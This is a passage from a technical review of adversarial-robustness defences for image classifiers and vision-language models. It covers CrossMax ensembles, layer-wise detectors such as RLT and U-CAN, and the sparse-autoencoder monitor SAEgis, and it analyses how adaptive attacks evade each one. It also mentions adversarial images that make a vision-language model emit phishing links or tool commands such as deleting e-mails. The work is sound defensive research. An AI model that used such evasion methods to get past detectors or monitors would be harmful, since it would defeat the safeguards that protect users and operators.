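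With a mean in place of CrossMax, the gradient pushes all three layers towards class two at once. The attacker still has to fool the real defence, but if enough layers change their predictions, CrossMax's prediction will change too. An attack on the mean could instead push one already fooled layer to an extreme, which CrossMax would ignore, but the results suggest that this was not much of a problem in practice.

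Fort and Lakshminarayanan presented it as an advantage that the layer supplying the k-th highest score changes as the attacker makes progress, which they compared to a game of cat and mouse. The nearest neighbours in the LID detector shifted in a similar way. Both defences confuse an attacker who differentiates them directly, but have less effect on one who optimises a simpler objective.

The table gives the percentage of images that the defended classifier still labelled correctly at 8/255.

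| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| Corrected adaptive attack | 10.9 | 13.6 |

The adaptive attack lowered robust accuracy by about 51 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 34 on CIFAR-100. The remaining accuracy on CIFAR-10 is far below the 73.7% of the best adversarially trained model in the original comparison. However, that figure was measured with AutoAttack and might also fall somewhat under an attack designed for that model.

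Zhang and colleagues used only 100 images, which gives a sampling error of six or seven points either way. That is too small to explain drops of this size, but it makes the exact figures only approximate. Zhang and colleagues also could not test the adversarially trained or larger versions, because the designers had not released them. The highest claims in the original paper, 78% on CIFAR-10 and 51% on CIFAR-100, have therefore not been independently tested.

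Those versions may well be more robust than the one Zhang and colleagues attacked, since training on adversarial images often gives some real protection. But they use the same random input and CrossMax rule, and the designers measured them with the same kind of evaluation that failed the unit test 40% of the time. The accuracies reported for these versions are probably too high as well.

The two sides are closer than the tone of their exchange suggests. Fort's figure of more than 20% and the attackers' 13.6% on CIFAR-100 come from different models and different attacks, so they could both be correct. Both are far below the original 48% but above the roughly 0% of an undefended network at this budget. The two sides still disagree about whether the last 10 or 20 points are real robustness or images that a better attack would also defeat, and the outside tests don't settle this.

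### Why readable perturbations did not prove robustness

Besides the AutoAttack results, Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed an "Interpretability-Robustness Hypothesis", that a model will be robust if attacks on it typically look meaningful to people. Perturbations against an ordinary classifier look like noise, but an attack on their model turned a pear into two apples by adding an edge down the middle, and another turned a cloud into a snowy mountain. They could also generate recognisable pictures of many classes from a plain grey square. Zhang and colleagues described this evidence as perhaps more convincing than the benchmark scores.

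The pictures came from much larger changes than the benchmark allows, up to 128/255 for the pear and the cloud, which is sixteen times the usual budget. They show where the gradient leads when the attack can make large changes. Robust accuracy at 8/255 depends on whether *any* image within that much smaller range gets the wrong label. Finding a meaningful change that leads to another class doesn't rule out a smaller, meaningless one that does the same.

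The designers' own experiments suggest another explanation for the readable images: the way the attack constructs the perturbation could make them readable. They attacked CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, and tried to turn a blank image into a photograph of Cambridge. Optimising the pixels directly produced noise. When they added random noise during the attack, a faint structure appeared. Random shifts brought out the shapes of buildings, and combining many resolutions in the perturbation produced a clear picture.

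CLIP was unchanged, so the improvement came from the attack method. The defended classifier's input stage also uses noise, shifts and several resolutions, and every gradient passes through it. Attacks on that classifier would therefore tend to look meaningful whether or not it was robust. The same technique also produced images that fooled commercial systems, including GPT-4, which described a sea turtle as a cannon after a perturbation of size 30/255. So a perturbation designed to look meaningful can also fool a model that isn't robust.

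The corrected attack's result is a counterexample to the hypothesis as stated. The defence was known for its readable perturbations, but the version tested kept only 10.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under this attack. Readable gradients may still accompany robustness in many models, but testing robustness requires a strong attack.

### An independent reproduction

A separate group rebuilt the defence at about the same time. Jabary's thesis, *Rethinking Adversarial Examples* (2025), is dated 1 January 2025, before Fort published his note. It concluded that the approach "shows promise" but that robustness without adversarial training remained out of reach.

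Jabary first wrote his own version, then switched to the designers' code once they shared it. That code included training steps that the paper did not mention, such as randomly shuffling the order of the resolutions. He compared all eight combinations of three options: random noise and shifts, shuffling, and light FGSM training. Shuffling alone made the network less robust, while using all three together consistently worked best. Reproducing the defence from the paper alone might therefore have given different results.

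The choice of k in CrossMax mattered much less. Jabary found a difference of about 0.1% between using the second- and third-highest scores on CIFAR-10, while the difference is 1–2% according to the reproduced model's description on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

His attacks included PGD, FGSM aimed at the whole ensemble, at single layers or at three layers together, and geometric patterns laid over the image. In the harder tests, the ensemble was consistently more accurate than the last layer alone, which supports the designers' observation that intermediate layers hold useful information when the final prediction is wrong. His results also agree with those of the corrected attack, since both studies found the architecture alone much less robust than first claimed.

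Jabary warns that his results need further testing. The model required graphics processors with at least 80 GB of memory, so he evaluated the final version only on CIFAR-10, which he considered too easy to be representative. Outside testers would also need far more computation to attack the largest version, which uses three networks and predictions from many layers of each, than was needed for the 100-image test of the demonstration model.

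## Layer-by-layer detectors trained without adversarial examples

Work on the multi-resolution self-ensemble showed that an attack on a network's final output left the predictions of most earlier layers almost unchanged. A detector can look for this mismatch without replacing the classifier. It learns how the layers behave on clean images and flags any image on which they behave differently. Since training uses no adversarial images, the designer doesn't have to guess which attack is coming. Dense-Layer-Analysis and the detector network of Metzen and colleagues relied on such a guess, which was often wrong.

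*Adversarial Examples Detection and Analysis with Layer-wise Autoencoders* (2020) describes an early system that checks several hidden layers of the classifier separately. Each layer has its own autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. An autoencoder trained only on clean images tends to reconstruct unfamiliar patterns poorly, so a large error suggests an attack. The deepest layers separated adversarial images from clean ones best.

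Checking each layer separately can miss an adversarial image whose features look normal at every layer but are inconsistent between layers. If an attacked photograph of a cat has ordinary cat features in the early layers and ordinary dog features in the late ones, each autoencoder may still reconstruct its own layer well. Two detectors published in 2025 instead test whether the features at one depth fit those at another. A third, also from 2025, adds a trained block to each layer to separate the classes more clearly, then combines the blocks' outputs.

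### Predicting deep features from early ones

Mumcu and Yilmaz (2025), in *Universal and Efficient Detection of Adversarial Data*, train a small regression model that takes the features of an early layer and predicts those of a deeper one. The classifier computes both sets of features anyway, so the detector only has to compare the prediction with the real deep features. If h(x) stands for the early features, g(x) for the deep ones and R for the regression model, the simplest score of this type is

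$$r(x) = \lVert g(x) - R(h(x))\rVert$$

and the detector flags an image when r(x) is large.

Mumcu and Yilmaz rely on attacks affecting layers to different degrees. If an attack hardly changes the early features, the model predicts nearly the same deep features as it did for the clean original. The real deep features have moved, because the classifier now gives a different label. The triangle inequality turns this into a lower limit on the error for an attacked image x':

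$$r(x') \ge \lVert g(x')-g(x)\rVert - \lVert R(h(x'))-R(h(x))\rVert - r(x)$$

Suppose the error on the clean image is 1, and the attack moves the deep features by 10 and the prediction by 2. The new error is then at least 10 − 2 − 1 = 7. If the prediction moves by 9 instead, the lower bound is 0, so the error may not increase.

The score therefore works only if the regression model fails to predict how the attack changes the deep features. A model that exactly reproduced the layers between h and g would predict these features perfectly for every image, including adversarial ones, and would detect nothing. For this reason, a small model may be better at detection as well as faster.

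Mumcu and Yilmaz describe their detector as highly effective, fast enough for real-time use, compatible with any network architecture, and applicable to video and audio as well as images. None of these properties protects it from an attacker who knows about it. The regression model has gradients, so the attacker can add r(x') to the loss and search for an image that fools the classifier and the regression model in the same way. Attacking the Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector is a similar task, with a twin network in place of the regression model, and Bryniarski and colleagues found images that fooled both networks every time with a perturbation limit of 8/255.

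### Recovering earlier layers from the last one

Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, work in the opposite direction. Their Recovery Testing (RT) takes the features at the last hidden layer and tries to reconstruct those of earlier layers. A separate small network, trained on clean images, does this for each earlier layer k and leaves a squared error e_k. With n layers, the score is

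$$\mathrm{RT}(x) = \left(\log n - H(p)\right)\cdot\log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_k e_k\right)$$

Here p is the list of errors after a softmax turns them into shares that add up to 1, and H is the entropy of those shares. Entropy is highest when all the shares are equal, so the first bracket is zero for equal errors and grows as the error concentrates in a few layers. The second factor measures the average size of the errors. An invented example with four layers shows how the two factors work together.

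| Errors at the four layers | Concentration | Log of the mean error | RT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 2, 2, 2, 6 | 1.12 | 1.10 | 1.24 |
| 6, 6, 6, 6 | 0 | 1.79 | 0 |

In the last row, an image with large errors everywhere scores no higher than a normal one. Real errors are never exactly equal, and the softmax exaggerates small differences, but an attacker who knows the detector can still lower RT by reducing the errors or making them more equal.

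Concentration also matters less than one would expect from the method's title. When Yun and colleagues removed that factor, the average AUROC over five attacks fell by only 0.010, compared with 0.100 when they removed the size of the errors.

They also prove that if a layer's error on clean images never exceeds c, an attack must raise that error whenever it changes the layer's features by more than 2c plus the change in their reconstruction. To apply this, they assume that the reconstruction changes little when the last layer changes.

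This fits poorly with another idea behind the method, that attacks leave early features largely intact and change the deep ones sharply. In that case the early features hardly move, but their reconstruction does, because it starts from a last layer that now resembles another class. The same reasoning works with the two changes swapped, so the error also rises if the reconstruction moves by more than 2c plus the change in the layer. RT can therefore detect a mismatch whether the early features or their reconstruction moved. To be sure of avoiding detection, an attacker has to move both together.

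### Testing the final step

RT can't check the final layer, which computes the class scores, because no later features exist from which to reconstruct them. Logit-layer Testing (LT) covers this step by changing the image slightly and measuring how the classifier responds. It uses one to six learned transformations of the image. Leaving out small constants that prevent division by zero, the score is

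$$\mathrm{LT}(x) = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\log\frac{H(x)\,\Delta\ell_g(x)}{\Delta z_g(x)}$$

G is the number of transformations, and H(x) is the entropy of the classifier's class probabilities, which is high when the probabilities are spread evenly across classes. Δℓ_g measures how far the class probabilities for the transformed image are from a distribution that gives the original label a probability of 1. Δz_g is the average change in the intermediate features.

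Each transformation initially leaves the image unchanged. Training on clean images then adjusts it to minimise LT, which favours transformations that change the intermediate features but not the answer. An adversarial image often lies close to a boundary between classes, so the same transformation may move it back across.

Suppose a transformation changes the intermediate features of a clean photograph and its adversarial copy by 0.5 each. The photograph has an entropy of 0.1 and a Δℓ of 0.02, so its score is log(0.1 × 0.02/0.5), or −5.5. The adversarial copy has an entropy of 0.5 and a Δℓ of 0.6, so its score is log(0.5 × 0.6/0.5), or −0.5. Δℓ is at least 0.5 whenever the transformation changes the top class.

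LT's dependence on entropy may be a weakness, because high-confidence images like those that evaded the local intrinsic dimensionality detector have an entropy close to zero, which lowers the score. Removing the entropy term reduced the average AUROC from 0.98 to 0.80. LT also often became less accurate as the perturbation budget grew, while RT generally improved.

### Joining the two scores

RT and LT have different scales, so the designers first convert each score to its percentile among clean images and then to the matching value on a standard normal curve. The 50th percentile becomes 0 and the 97.7th becomes 2. The combined score, RLT, is the sum of the squares:

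$$\mathrm{RLT}(x) = \mathrm{RT}_{\text{norm}}(x)^2 + \mathrm{LT}_{\text{norm}}(x)^2$$

An image at the 97.7th percentile on RT and the 50th on LT scores 4. If RT and LT were independent on clean images, a threshold of about 6 would give a 5% false positive rate. The system would then accept this image but reject one at the 97.7th percentile on both, which scores 8.

Squaring makes unusually low scores as suspicious as unusually high ones. This partly addresses the weakness of LT, because an image classified with abnormal certainty can now be flagged for its low score. To avoid detection, an attacker has to keep scores near the middle of the range for clean images.

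### Do attacks cause a few large shifts?

To test the assumption behind the method, Yun and colleagues compared clean images with altered versions and measured how much the difference grew from one layer to the next. With D_k features at layer k, and again without the small constants, the growth is

$$A_k = \frac{d_{k+1}}{d_k}, \qquad d_k = \frac{\lVert z_k(x')-z_k(x)\rVert^2}{D_k}$$

where z_k(x) holds the layer's features. If the average squared difference is 0.2 at one layer and 1.0 at the next, A is 5. For each step between layers, they set a limit at three standard deviations above the mean growth under random crops, flips and noise.

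Across three datasets and four networks, 87.5% of the attacked images exceeded the limit somewhere in the network, compared with 3.6% of the harmlessly altered ones. In attacked images, the step with the largest growth accounted for an average of 70% of the total growth. The 70% figure would be more informative alongside the same figure for crops, flips and noise, since harmless changes may also grow mainly at one step.

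The assumption holds less well for some attacks than others. About 24% of images from the Carlini and Wagner attack, and 20% of those from AutoAttack, stayed within the limit at every step. LT exceeded its own limit on roughly half of these, which is a good reason to add it. All of these measurements require the clean original, which a working detector never has, so RT must infer from a single image what A measures from a pair.

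### Static results, false alarms and cost

The table gives the AUROC for each score on CIFAR-10 with a 110-layer ResNet and on ImageNet with DenseNet-121. BEYOND is a 2024 detector that uses a large, separately trained network to compare an image with altered copies of itself.

| Score | CIFAR-10, FGSM | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-10, Square | ImageNet, FGSM | ImageNet, PGD | ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner |
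|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.854 | 0.943 | 1.000 | 0.922 |
| LT | 0.975 | 0.996 | 0.975 | 0.962 | 0.979 | 0.941 |
| RLT | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.960 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 0.912 |
| BEYOND | 0.989 | 0.992 | 0.993 | 0.976 | 0.963 | 0.955 |

RLT did worse than LT against Square, an attack that changes random square regions and needs no gradients. Against the Carlini and Wagner attack on ImageNet, the combination did worse than either part. A designer who knew the attack in advance would sometimes do better with a single score.

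RLT's CIFAR-10 results look weaker at fixed false positive rates. At 8/255 and a false positive rate of 5%, RLT caught 99% of PGD images, 90% of Carlini and Wagner images, 89% of AutoAttack images and 85% of FGSM images. At a false positive rate of 1%, it caught only 58% of FGSM images.

The AutoAttack figures are hard to reconcile. A detector that detects 89% of attacks at a false positive rate of 5%, and only 94% at 50%, can't have an AUROC above about 0.96, yet the main comparison gives 0.9999 for the same dataset, network and nominal budget. Some other part of the set-up must have differed. The detection rates are the safer guide to performance in use.

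The false positive rate depends on how closely new images resemble the non-adversarial ones used to set the threshold. Yun and colleagues set the threshold for a rate of 5% and measured 5.6% on new test images. Changes in brightness or contrast made little difference, but pixelation raised the rate to 79% and strong Gaussian noise raised it to 35%. Resetting the threshold on non-adversarial images with the same defect brought the rate back to about 5%, but this works only if the operator knows the incoming images have changed.

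On the CIFAR-10 ResNet, RLT adds 2.6 million parameters, about 1.5 times the size of the small classifier, while BEYOND adds 20.6 million. Much smaller recovery networks also worked. In a CIFAR-100 test against PGD, a version with 4% as many parameters as the classifier had an AUROC of 0.996, compared with 0.998 for the largest. On MobileNet, a lighter classifier, similar reductions in size lowered the AUROC from 0.974 to 0.877.

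The choice of layers had a modest effect. The ResNet has 56 points where features can be read, and the designers varied where both tests start. Compared with the best setting, the average AUROC was 0.013 lower when both tests started at the first point and 0.008 lower when they started at the 30th, so the first half of the network contributed little. The best setting used different starting points for RT and LT. Choosing that setting by AUROC requires adversarial images, even though training the detector does not.

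### The designers' attacks on RLT

Yun and colleagues tried two attacks in which the attacker had full knowledge of the classifier and detector. They report the share of initially correctly classified images for which the attacker failed, because either the classifier still gave the right label or the detector flagged the image. Subtracting this share from 100% gives the attacker's success rate.

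The first test used the orthogonal attack of Bryniarski and colleagues. The table gives the percentage of images on which each system withstood the attack.

| Detector | ε = 0.01, 5% false positives | ε = 0.01, 50% false positives | ε = 8/255, 5% false positives | ε = 8/255, 50% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLT | 75.4 | 99.6 | 33.7 | 80.8 |
| BEYOND | 88.4 | 98.8 | 13.8 | 48.2 |
| Dense-Layer-Analysis | 62.6 | 83.7 | 0 | 28.2 |
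| Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector | 6.9 | 23.4 | 0 | 1.6 |

The last two rows are 100 minus the success rates that Bryniarski and colleagues had published for targeted attacks on other classifiers, so the comparison with RLT is rough. These rows also cover only the orthogonal attack, although the selective variant was far more effective against Dense-Layer-Analysis at the smaller budget.

The RLT paper doesn't report a selective attack, but its measurements suggest that one was worth trying. On successful PGD images, the gradient for fooling the classifier and the gradient for lowering RT were strongly opposed, with a median cosine of −0.76 (−1 means exactly opposite). Projecting one gradient at right angles to the other therefore shortens it by about a third, which the selective attack avoids.

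Their other attack minimised a weighted sum of the two goals within 8/255:

$$-L(x',y) + \lambda\,\mathrm{RLT}(x')$$

Here L is the classifier's loss on the correct label y. The attack used BPDA to get gradients through the conversion to percentiles, and each run took 50 steps of 0.002 from a random starting point. At a 5% false positive rate, the system withstood the attack on between 20.7% and 23.4% of images, depending on λ. It had withstood ordinary PGD on 99.3% of images at the same budget and false positive rate.

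Even this result probably overstates the detector's robustness. Fifty steps are few for a search with two conflicting goals. The designers tried weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and the largest weakened the system most at every false positive rate. At 25% false positives, for example, the system withstood the attack on 54%, 51% and 44% of images respectively. The attack's best weight may therefore be above 1.

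The two attacks also lead to different conclusions about whether combining RT and LT helps. At 8/255 and 50% false positives, RT withstood the orthogonal attack on 56% of images, LT on 55% and the combination on 81%. Under the weighted attack, the figures were 76% for RT, 46% for LT and 69% for the combination, so RT alone did better than the combination. Taking the more damaging attack in each case gives 56% for RT, 46% for LT and 69% for the combination, so combining them still helps, but by about half as much as under the orthogonal attack alone. At 5% false positives the gain may nearly disappear, since each single score withstood the orthogonal attack on about 17% of images and the combination withstood the weighted attack on 21%.

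To check for gradient masking, Yun and colleagues ran SimBA, an attack that needs no gradients, with 1,000 queries per image. The attack failed on 5.5% of images against the undefended classifier and on 97.6% against the protected system. But SimBA used only the classifier's output, not the detector's, so this was a static test and can't show whether the detector's gradients misled the other two attacks. A gradient-free attack that also queried the RLT score would be more informative.

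Pairing the detector with a classifier trained on adversarial images raised the figure under the weighted attack to 93%. In a separate test with three such classifiers, the paired systems resisted between 75% and 83% of adversarial images, so the benefit depends on the classifier and how results are counted. Yun and colleagues acknowledge that the detector alone has serious difficulty at low false positive rates, and they call for testing against stronger attacks with more restarts.

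### Contrastive auxiliary networks

RLT tests how well the classifier's unmodified features fit together. U-CAN, introduced in *Pulling Back the Curtain* (Mizrahi, Lapid and Sipper, 2025), first trains extra blocks to reshape the features at each layer so that the classes lie further apart. The classifier itself stays fixed.

1. Attach a block to each of 16 places in ResNet-50, 13 in VGG-16 or 12 in a vision transformer (ViT).
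2. In each block, a 1×1 convolution reduces the number of channels, and pooling averages over positions in the image. The block then scales the result to length 1, so that every image becomes a point on a sphere.
3. Train the blocks on clean images, so that images of the same class gather around a learned centre on each sphere.
4. Keep the blocks that separate the classes best, and pass their outputs to an existing detection method, called the aggregator.

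Training uses a loss called ArcFace, which comes from face recognition. Let θ_y be the angle between the image and the centre of its correct class, and θ_j its angle to the centre of another class j. The standard form of the loss for block k is

$$\mathcal{L}_k = -\log\frac{e^{s\cos(\theta_y+m)}}{e^{s\cos(\theta_y+m)} + \sum_{j\ne y} e^{s\cos\theta_j}}$$

and the system minimises the average over all blocks. (The paper prints the scale s in front of each exponential, where it would cancel out.) The margin m makes training stricter. With a margin of 30°, an image 40° from its own centre counts as 70° away. If another centre is 60° away, the loss treats the image as closer to the wrong class, although it is closer to the right one. Training has to bring it within 30° of its own centre to remove the conflict.

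The method needs class labels for the clean images. "Unsupervised", the designers' term, refers only to the absence of adversarial ones.

### Choosing and combining the blocks

To choose the blocks, Mizrahi and colleagues measure on clean validation images how much closer each image lies to its own class centre than to the others:

$$C_k = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\cos\theta_y - \operatorname{mean}_{j\ne y}\cos\theta_j\right)$$

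An image with a cosine of 0.8 to its own centre and an average cosine of −0.1 to the others gives 0.45. The method then uses every block from a starting point onwards, which ranges from the third block to the eighth depending on the network and dataset. The paper doesn't report how performance changes with the starting point or the number of blocks, so it is unclear how much the selection rule contributes.

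The rule favours late layers, where clean classes are best separated, but these layers aren't necessarily sensitive to attacks. Sotgiu and colleagues observed that an adversarial image can look like a genuine member of the wrong class late in the network. A block there may place it close to the wrong class's centre. The detector then depends on an earlier block placing the image elsewhere, and on an aggregator that responds to the disagreement.

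The experiments used two aggregators, Deep k-Nearest Neighbors (DKNN), which checks whether an input's neighbours at each layer consistently support one class, and Deep Neural Rejection (DNR), which uses support vector machines. Across three datasets, three networks, three attacks and two perturbation budgets, the blocks raised the average F1 score from 82.1% to 87.3% with DKNN and from 78.3% to 90.1% with DNR.

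The results behind DNR's average differ widely. The table gives F1 scores in per cent, averaged here over the six combinations of attack and budget. The last column is for an adaptive attack. "Mammals" has 13,751 photographs in 45 classes, and the ImageNet set has only six classes.

| Dataset and network | DNR alone | DNR with U-CAN | DNR with U-CAN, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 67.0 | 83.0 | 69.7 |
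| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 73.1 | 80.5 | 73.2 |
| CIFAR-10, ViT | 67.3 | 96.3 | 80.6 |
| Mammals, ResNet-50 | 98.0 | 92.2 | 66.6 |
| Mammals, VGG-16 | 68.2 | 84.2 | 66.6 |
| Mammals, ViT | 66.6 | 95.2 | 66.6 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 99.2 | 94.1 | 66.4 |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 98.7 | 88.9 | 67.8 |
| ImageNet, ViT | 66.4 | 96.9 | 72.2 |

On the vision transformer, DNR alone did hardly better than flagging every image, which scores 66.7%. Adding the blocks fixed this, and that improvement accounts for most of the average gain. In the three cases where DNR already worked well, the blocks made it worse, including by 10 points on the ImageNet VGG-16. The results support using the blocks on networks whose raw features suit the aggregator poorly, but not on every network.

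For each combination of method, attack, budget, network and dataset, Mizrahi and colleagues also chose the threshold that gave the highest F1 score. This requires labelled adversarial images from the attack being tested. A defender who trains without such images wouldn't have them for setting the threshold either, and would probably get lower F1 scores. RLT's thresholds come from clean images alone.

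The blocks add about 1% to the parameters of VGG-16 and the vision transformer, and make up about a quarter of the total for ResNet-50. They can save time by giving the aggregator shorter vectors. On one processor thread, a batch of eight images took 0.84 seconds on average with U-CAN and DNR together. The nine times listed for DNR alone average 2.0 seconds, although the paper gives their average as 0.80.

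### The adaptive attack on the blocks

For the adaptive test, Mizrahi and colleagues ran 400 iterations of an attack that Sitawarin and Wagner designed in 2019 against DKNN. The attack uses a smooth approximation of the neighbour vote to move an image's features at several layers towards those of clean images from the nearest wrong class. In this test, the 100 nearest images from the target class guided the attack.

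Under adaptive attack, the average F1 score of U-CAN with DNR fell from 90.1% to 70.0%, only about three points above the score for flagging everything. In four of the nine cases it had no advantage over flagging everything. DKNN without the blocks scored slightly higher under the same attack, at 71.2%. Mizrahi and colleagues' conclusion that the blocks add no further weakness under adaptive attack is fair, but the blocks also add little protection against it.

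A better attack could well remove the rest. This one targets nearest neighbours, but the system uses support vector machines. The blocks consist of smooth operations that pass gradients easily, so an attacker could send gradients directly through the blocks and the combiner, using the corrections that Pintor and colleagues used to break the original DNR.

MeetSafe, another detector from 2025, is claimed to detect adversarial images even when the attacker has full knowledge of the system. The claim means little without the perturbation budget, the attacker's loss and the false positive rate. In tests by RLT's designers, attackers with full knowledge failed on 99.6% of images in the test most favourable to RLT and on 20.7% in the least favourable.

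### Which layers does an attack disturb?

The three main systems rest on different assumptions about where an attack leaves its traces. The regression detector works only if early features stay nearly the same while deep ones change. RLT assumes a few sudden jumps but doesn't fix their position in advance. U-CAN relies on the run of later layers that best separates clean classes.

A static attack, which targets only the final output, may well satisfy all three assumptions at once. The layer-wise autoencoders worked best at the deepest layers, and RLT lost little performance when it used only the second half of the network. In Fort and Lakshminarayanan's probe experiments, the label changed only near the end of the network.

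The same experiments show why the assumptions can fail. Attacks on early layers mainly disturbed early layers, so where the traces appear depends on what the attacker optimises. To evade the regression detector, the attacker can disturb the early features enough that the regression model also predicts the wrong class. To evade RLT, the attacker needs changes that grow gradually, with the early features and their reconstructions moving together. To evade U-CAN, the attacker has to make the selected blocks agree on one wrong class, but can do anything to the layers before the starting point.

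## Watching several layers of a vision-language model

A vision-language model takes an image and a text prompt and writes an answer, so an attacker who alters the image can change much more than one label. *AVERT* (Nguyen, Ho and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to classify an image and gets the attacker's text instead. In the attacks it covers, that text may be an advertisement, a phishing link or a command to a connected tool, for example to delete all the user's e-mails. Detectors that compare class scores or class centres are hard to apply here because a written answer has no fixed list of classes. But the model still processes the image through many layers before it answers, and a designer can look for traces of the attack in those layers.

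Most vision-language models have three parts. A vision encoder, usually a transformer, cuts the image into small square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token. Its layers, called blocks, update every token using information from the others. A small network called the projection layer then converts the image tokens into the form the language model uses for words, and the language model writes the answer from the image and the prompt.

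### Sparse autoencoders

*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) describes SAEgis, a detector that monitors the vision encoder and the projection layer. An ordinary autoencoder compresses its input, but a sparse autoencoder (SAE) expands it into a much longer list of numbers, called features, and allows only a few of them to differ from zero at a time. For the activations h of one token, a common form is

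$$z = \operatorname{TopK}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d z + b_d$$

TopK keeps the largest values and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the weights W and offsets b to bring ĥ close to h. Because the SAE must rebuild each token from only a few features, training tends to make each feature represent a pattern that recurs in the data. In SAEgis, every SAE has 32,768 features, and at most 64 are active for any token.

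The designers trained separate SAEs at nine points in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open-weight model, on 500,000 ordinary samples. Clean and adversarial images differ in which SAE features they activate. The SAEs rebuild both kinds of image about equally well, so flagging badly rebuilt images, as the layer-wise autoencoders of 2020 did, doesn't work here.

Horiba, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *Detect and Suppress*, saw something similar in a model that controls a robot. They trained an SAE on clean runs only, then repeatedly switched an adversarial patch on and off in the camera image. Several SAE features switched on and off with the patch.

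### Choosing features and flagging an image

To find the features that respond to attacks, SAEgis's designers ran 800 clean and 100 adversarial images through the model with the prompt "Describe this image." They gave feature i a score on each image x:

$$s_i(x) = \max_t a_{i,t}(x)\cdot\log\left(1+n_i(x)\right)$$

Here a_{i,t} is the feature's activation at image token t, and n_i is the number of image tokens where it is active. A feature that peaks at 4 and is active on 100 tokens scores 4 × ln 101, or 18.5. One that peaks at 8 and is active on only 9 tokens scores 8 × ln 10, or 18.4. The score therefore gives similar weight to faint, widespread responses and strong, local ones.

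They then subtracted each feature's average score on clean images from its average on adversarial images, and kept the 256 features with the largest difference. So the SAE can be trained without adversarial images, but building the detector still requires some. In one test on a new dataset, ten adversarial images were enough for an F1 score of about 80%.

To judge a new image, SAEgis counts how many of the selected features S are active at each image token and averages the count over the set of image tokens T:

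$$N(x) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\sum_{i\in S}\mathbf{1}\left[a_{i,t}(x)>0\right]$$

The detector flags the image if N(x) exceeds a threshold, set so that 2% of 100 held-out clean images would exceed it. The threshold is a rough estimate because it depends on only a few unusual images.

The averaging also weakens local evidence. If a printed patch covers 5% of the tokens and activates 20 selected features at each, it raises N by only 1. The selection score was meant to allow for local attacks, but the flagging rule largely undoes this. All three tested attacks spread their changes over the whole image, so the tests didn't measure how much the averaging hurts detection of local attacks.

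### Three depths at nearly one resolution

Three of the nine points worked best: the first block of the vision encoder (block 0), block 10, and the output of the projection layer. The single-layer version of SAEgis normally uses the projection layer. The ensemble computes N at all three points, takes the unweighted average, and sets a new threshold using clean images. Unlike RLT, which first puts its two scores on a common scale, the ensemble averages the raw counts, so a layer whose counts vary more has more influence.

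The designers chose these points by comparing results in one of the settings they also report, where features are selected on photographs and tested on medical images. The result for that setting may therefore be slightly inflated.

A transformer like this has no feature pyramid inside its vision encoder. The number of image tokens stays the same from the first block to the last, whereas a ResNet's feature maps shrink with depth. Blocks 0 and 10 represent the image at the same resolution, so SAEgis combines features from different depths but not different scales. Qwen2.5-VL's projection layer merges each 2×2 group of patches into one token, but SAEgis averages over all the tokens before it combines the layers, so it doesn't use the difference in scale or where in the image the features were active.

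Which layers to monitor also depends on the model. The designers avoided the newer Qwen3-VL because it feeds visual information into several layers of the language model. Monitoring the main projection layer alone would therefore miss some of the ways an image can affect the answer.

### New datasets and new attacks

The tests used two sets of natural images (NIPS17 and LLaVA) and one set of medical images. The attacks were SSA-CWA (2023) and the stronger M-Attack and FOA-Attack (both 2025). All three generate adversarial images using other models and rely on those images transferring to the target model. Each test had 100 clean and 100 adversarial images.

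The designers compared SAEgis with two other detectors. The "dense" detector checks whether a layer's ordinary activations are closer to the average for clean images or the average for adversarial ones, and its ensemble version uses the same three points as SAEgis. PIP gives the model an irrelevant question about the image and classifies the resulting attention pattern. The table gives average percentages, with the last row calculated from the individual results. Recall is the detection rate.

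| Changed since feature selection | One layer: precision | Recall | F1 | Ensemble: precision | Recall | F1 | Dense ensemble, F1 | PIP, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98.1 | 89.9 | 93.7 | 97.7 | 97.0 | 97.3 | 98.0 | 95.0 |
| Dataset | 93.3 | 85.3 | 88.4 | 93.1 | 96.2 | 94.4 | 82.2 | 79.4 |
| Attack | 95.2 | 40.7 | 56.0 | 98.6 | 95.8 | 97.2 | 98.0 | 89.3 |

When the attack changed, the projection layer alone missed most of the adversarial images. The ensemble recovered nearly all of this loss, but much of the improvement came from including a better layer, block 0, which alone had an average recall of 90.5% and an F1 score of 94.2%.

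The dense ensemble did slightly better than SAEgis on a new attack, but SAEgis's sparse features helped when the dataset changed. On the new dataset, the dense ensemble caught almost every attack but also flagged many clean images, which lowered its precision to 71.4%.

M-Attack and FOA-Attack activate almost the same selected features, so testing on both amounts to little more than testing on one new attack. No test changed the attack and the dataset together, although a detector in use would often face both changes at once.

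The SAEgis paper suggests that block 0 works well because early blocks respond to fine texture, which different attacks disturb in similar ways. Random noise and heavy compression also disturb fine texture. Ma and colleagues guarded against mistaking noise for an attack by including noisy images when they trained their LID detector. The SAEgis tests have no such control, so some of the features may respond to any disturbance of the pixels.

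### What the extra layers added

The designers also tested every combination of the three layers on medical images. They selected features using SSA-CWA and tested them against M-Attack. The last column gives the number of false alarms implied by the precision and recall.

| Layers | Precision | Recall | F1 | False alarms per 100 clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block 0 | 97.6 | 83 | 89.7 | 2 |
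| Block 10 | 100.0 | 56 | 71.7 | 0 |
| Projection | 96.7 | 30 | 45.8 | 1 |
| Blocks 0 and 10 | 98.7 | 79 | 87.7 | 1 |
| Block 0 and projection | 96.7 | 90 | 93.2 | 3 |
| Block 10 and projection | 97.7 | 88 | 92.6 | 2 |
| All three | 97.8 | 90 | 93.7 | 2 |

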